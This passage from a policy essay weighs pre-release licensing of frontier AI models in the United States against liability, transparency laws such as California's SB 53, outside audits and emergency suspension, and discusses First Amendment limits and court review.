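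The conditions for approval could also expand. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, suggests that officials might begin by asking for proof that a model won't help build a cyber weapon, and that a later administration might ask why the model's answers conflict with federal policy. A developer would be under pressure to give in, because it could not earn anything from a finished model until officials approved it. Loesel cites China, where he says a light registration system grew into a licence. China is a weak precedent, because controlling public opinion was an aim of its 2023 rules from the start. The Trump administration's executive order against "woke AI", which the Center for American Progress cites, is better evidence that an American government might try to influence what models say.

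Neither that order nor the shutdown of Fable in June required a licensing law. Supporters of a licence can therefore argue that a statute would limit a power the government already uses. Whether it would do so depends largely on whether the new law replaces the older powers or adds to them.

American courts could strike down some forms of licence. The First Amendment protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules requiring official permission before someone speaks. Mark and Scher (2025) think approval is a sound way to restrict dangerous models, and in *Governing AI R&D* they expect it to survive a challenge. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely partly on a 1990s case about an encryption program, in which a district court treated software as speech but an appeals court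 did not extend this to code that only machines read. That case isn't binding on other courts. Mark and Scher also think that text people write with a model is probably protected.

Even if models count as speech, Mark and Scher argue, courts would probably allow an approval system with enough procedural safeguards. When the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system in 1965, it said such a system must decide quickly, allow prompt review by a court and put the burden of proof on the censor. The last requirement conflicts with drug-style approval, which puts the burden on the company. Courts have since required less of permit systems that don't consider what people want to say, so a test of whether a model can break into computers has a better chance of being upheld than a test of its political answers.

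Constitutional protection helps only if a company is willing to sue the agency that will judge its next model. The Center for American Progress therefore wants the law to require disclosure of any restriction, guarantee access to the courts and perhaps let Congress overrule the decision. Published standards would let outsiders check whether officials treat companies alike, and a deadline would stop officials from blocking a model by never ruling on it.

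Court review is less useful when a lawsuit takes longer than a model stays competitive. A law could make a refusal lapse after 30 days unless a judge extends it, so that the government bears the risk of a slow case. That would be reasonable for a model on the developer's own servers but dangerous for open weights, because people could make permanent copies even if the refusal lapsed for only a day. Writing the standards could also take too long. Mark and Scher see the slow rulemaking procedures that American agencies must follow as the largest legal obstacle to approval.

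### What could replace a licence

Many opponents of a licence want the government to keep testing models by agreement with developers. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) praises CAISI, at its best, as a collaborator and contrasts it with the EU's reliance on compliance and penalties. Voluntary tests can find faults, but they cannot stop a developer that refuses to fix them. The table compares a licence with four other tools.

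| Tool | Harm it can help prevent | Harm it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Damage that victims can trace to a developer able to pay, such as a break-in by its agents | Disasters that cost more than the developer owns, and misuse that nobody can trace |
| Transparency law | Harm from careless practices that outsiders can spot in published plans and incident reports | Release of a model whose developer has openly described its dangers |
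| Outside audits | Harm from weak security or poor containment, including during internal use | Harm from dangers that auditors cannot detect or that the developer ignores |
| Emergency suspension | Continued misuse of a model on the developer's servers | Harm before officials act, and misuse of published or stolen weights |
| Licence before release | Release of a model that tests have shown to be dangerous | Harm during training and internal use, and misuse of models outside the law's reach |

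Liability does not delay any release, but it can still discourage useful products. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. A developer might likewise avoid medical uses of its models because an injured patient could easily trace the harm.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also tell the state's emergency office about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot refuse a model.

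*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's law lets companies design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later rules, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. According to the paper, California still needs better ways to evaluate models, must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and should prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

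Requiring disclosure instead of a licence doesn't avoid the constitutional question. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) point out in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws that force companies to disclose information may also violate the First Amendment, and that California is an early test.

Outside auditors can prevent harm only if the developer acts on their findings or someone with power over the developer receives them. For example, an auditor who finds a faulty test environment could have a duty to tell a regulator that can order the tests to stop.

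A power to suspend a model places little burden on developers until officials use it. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may need a clear but temporary power to do this, and cites the proposed AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt to address such issues. The shutdown of Fable showed how fast such a power can work, and how much it can harm customers when there is no agreed test of how serious a fault is. A suspension law could require officials to give the developer their evidence immediately and to restrict only the dangerous function where technically possible.
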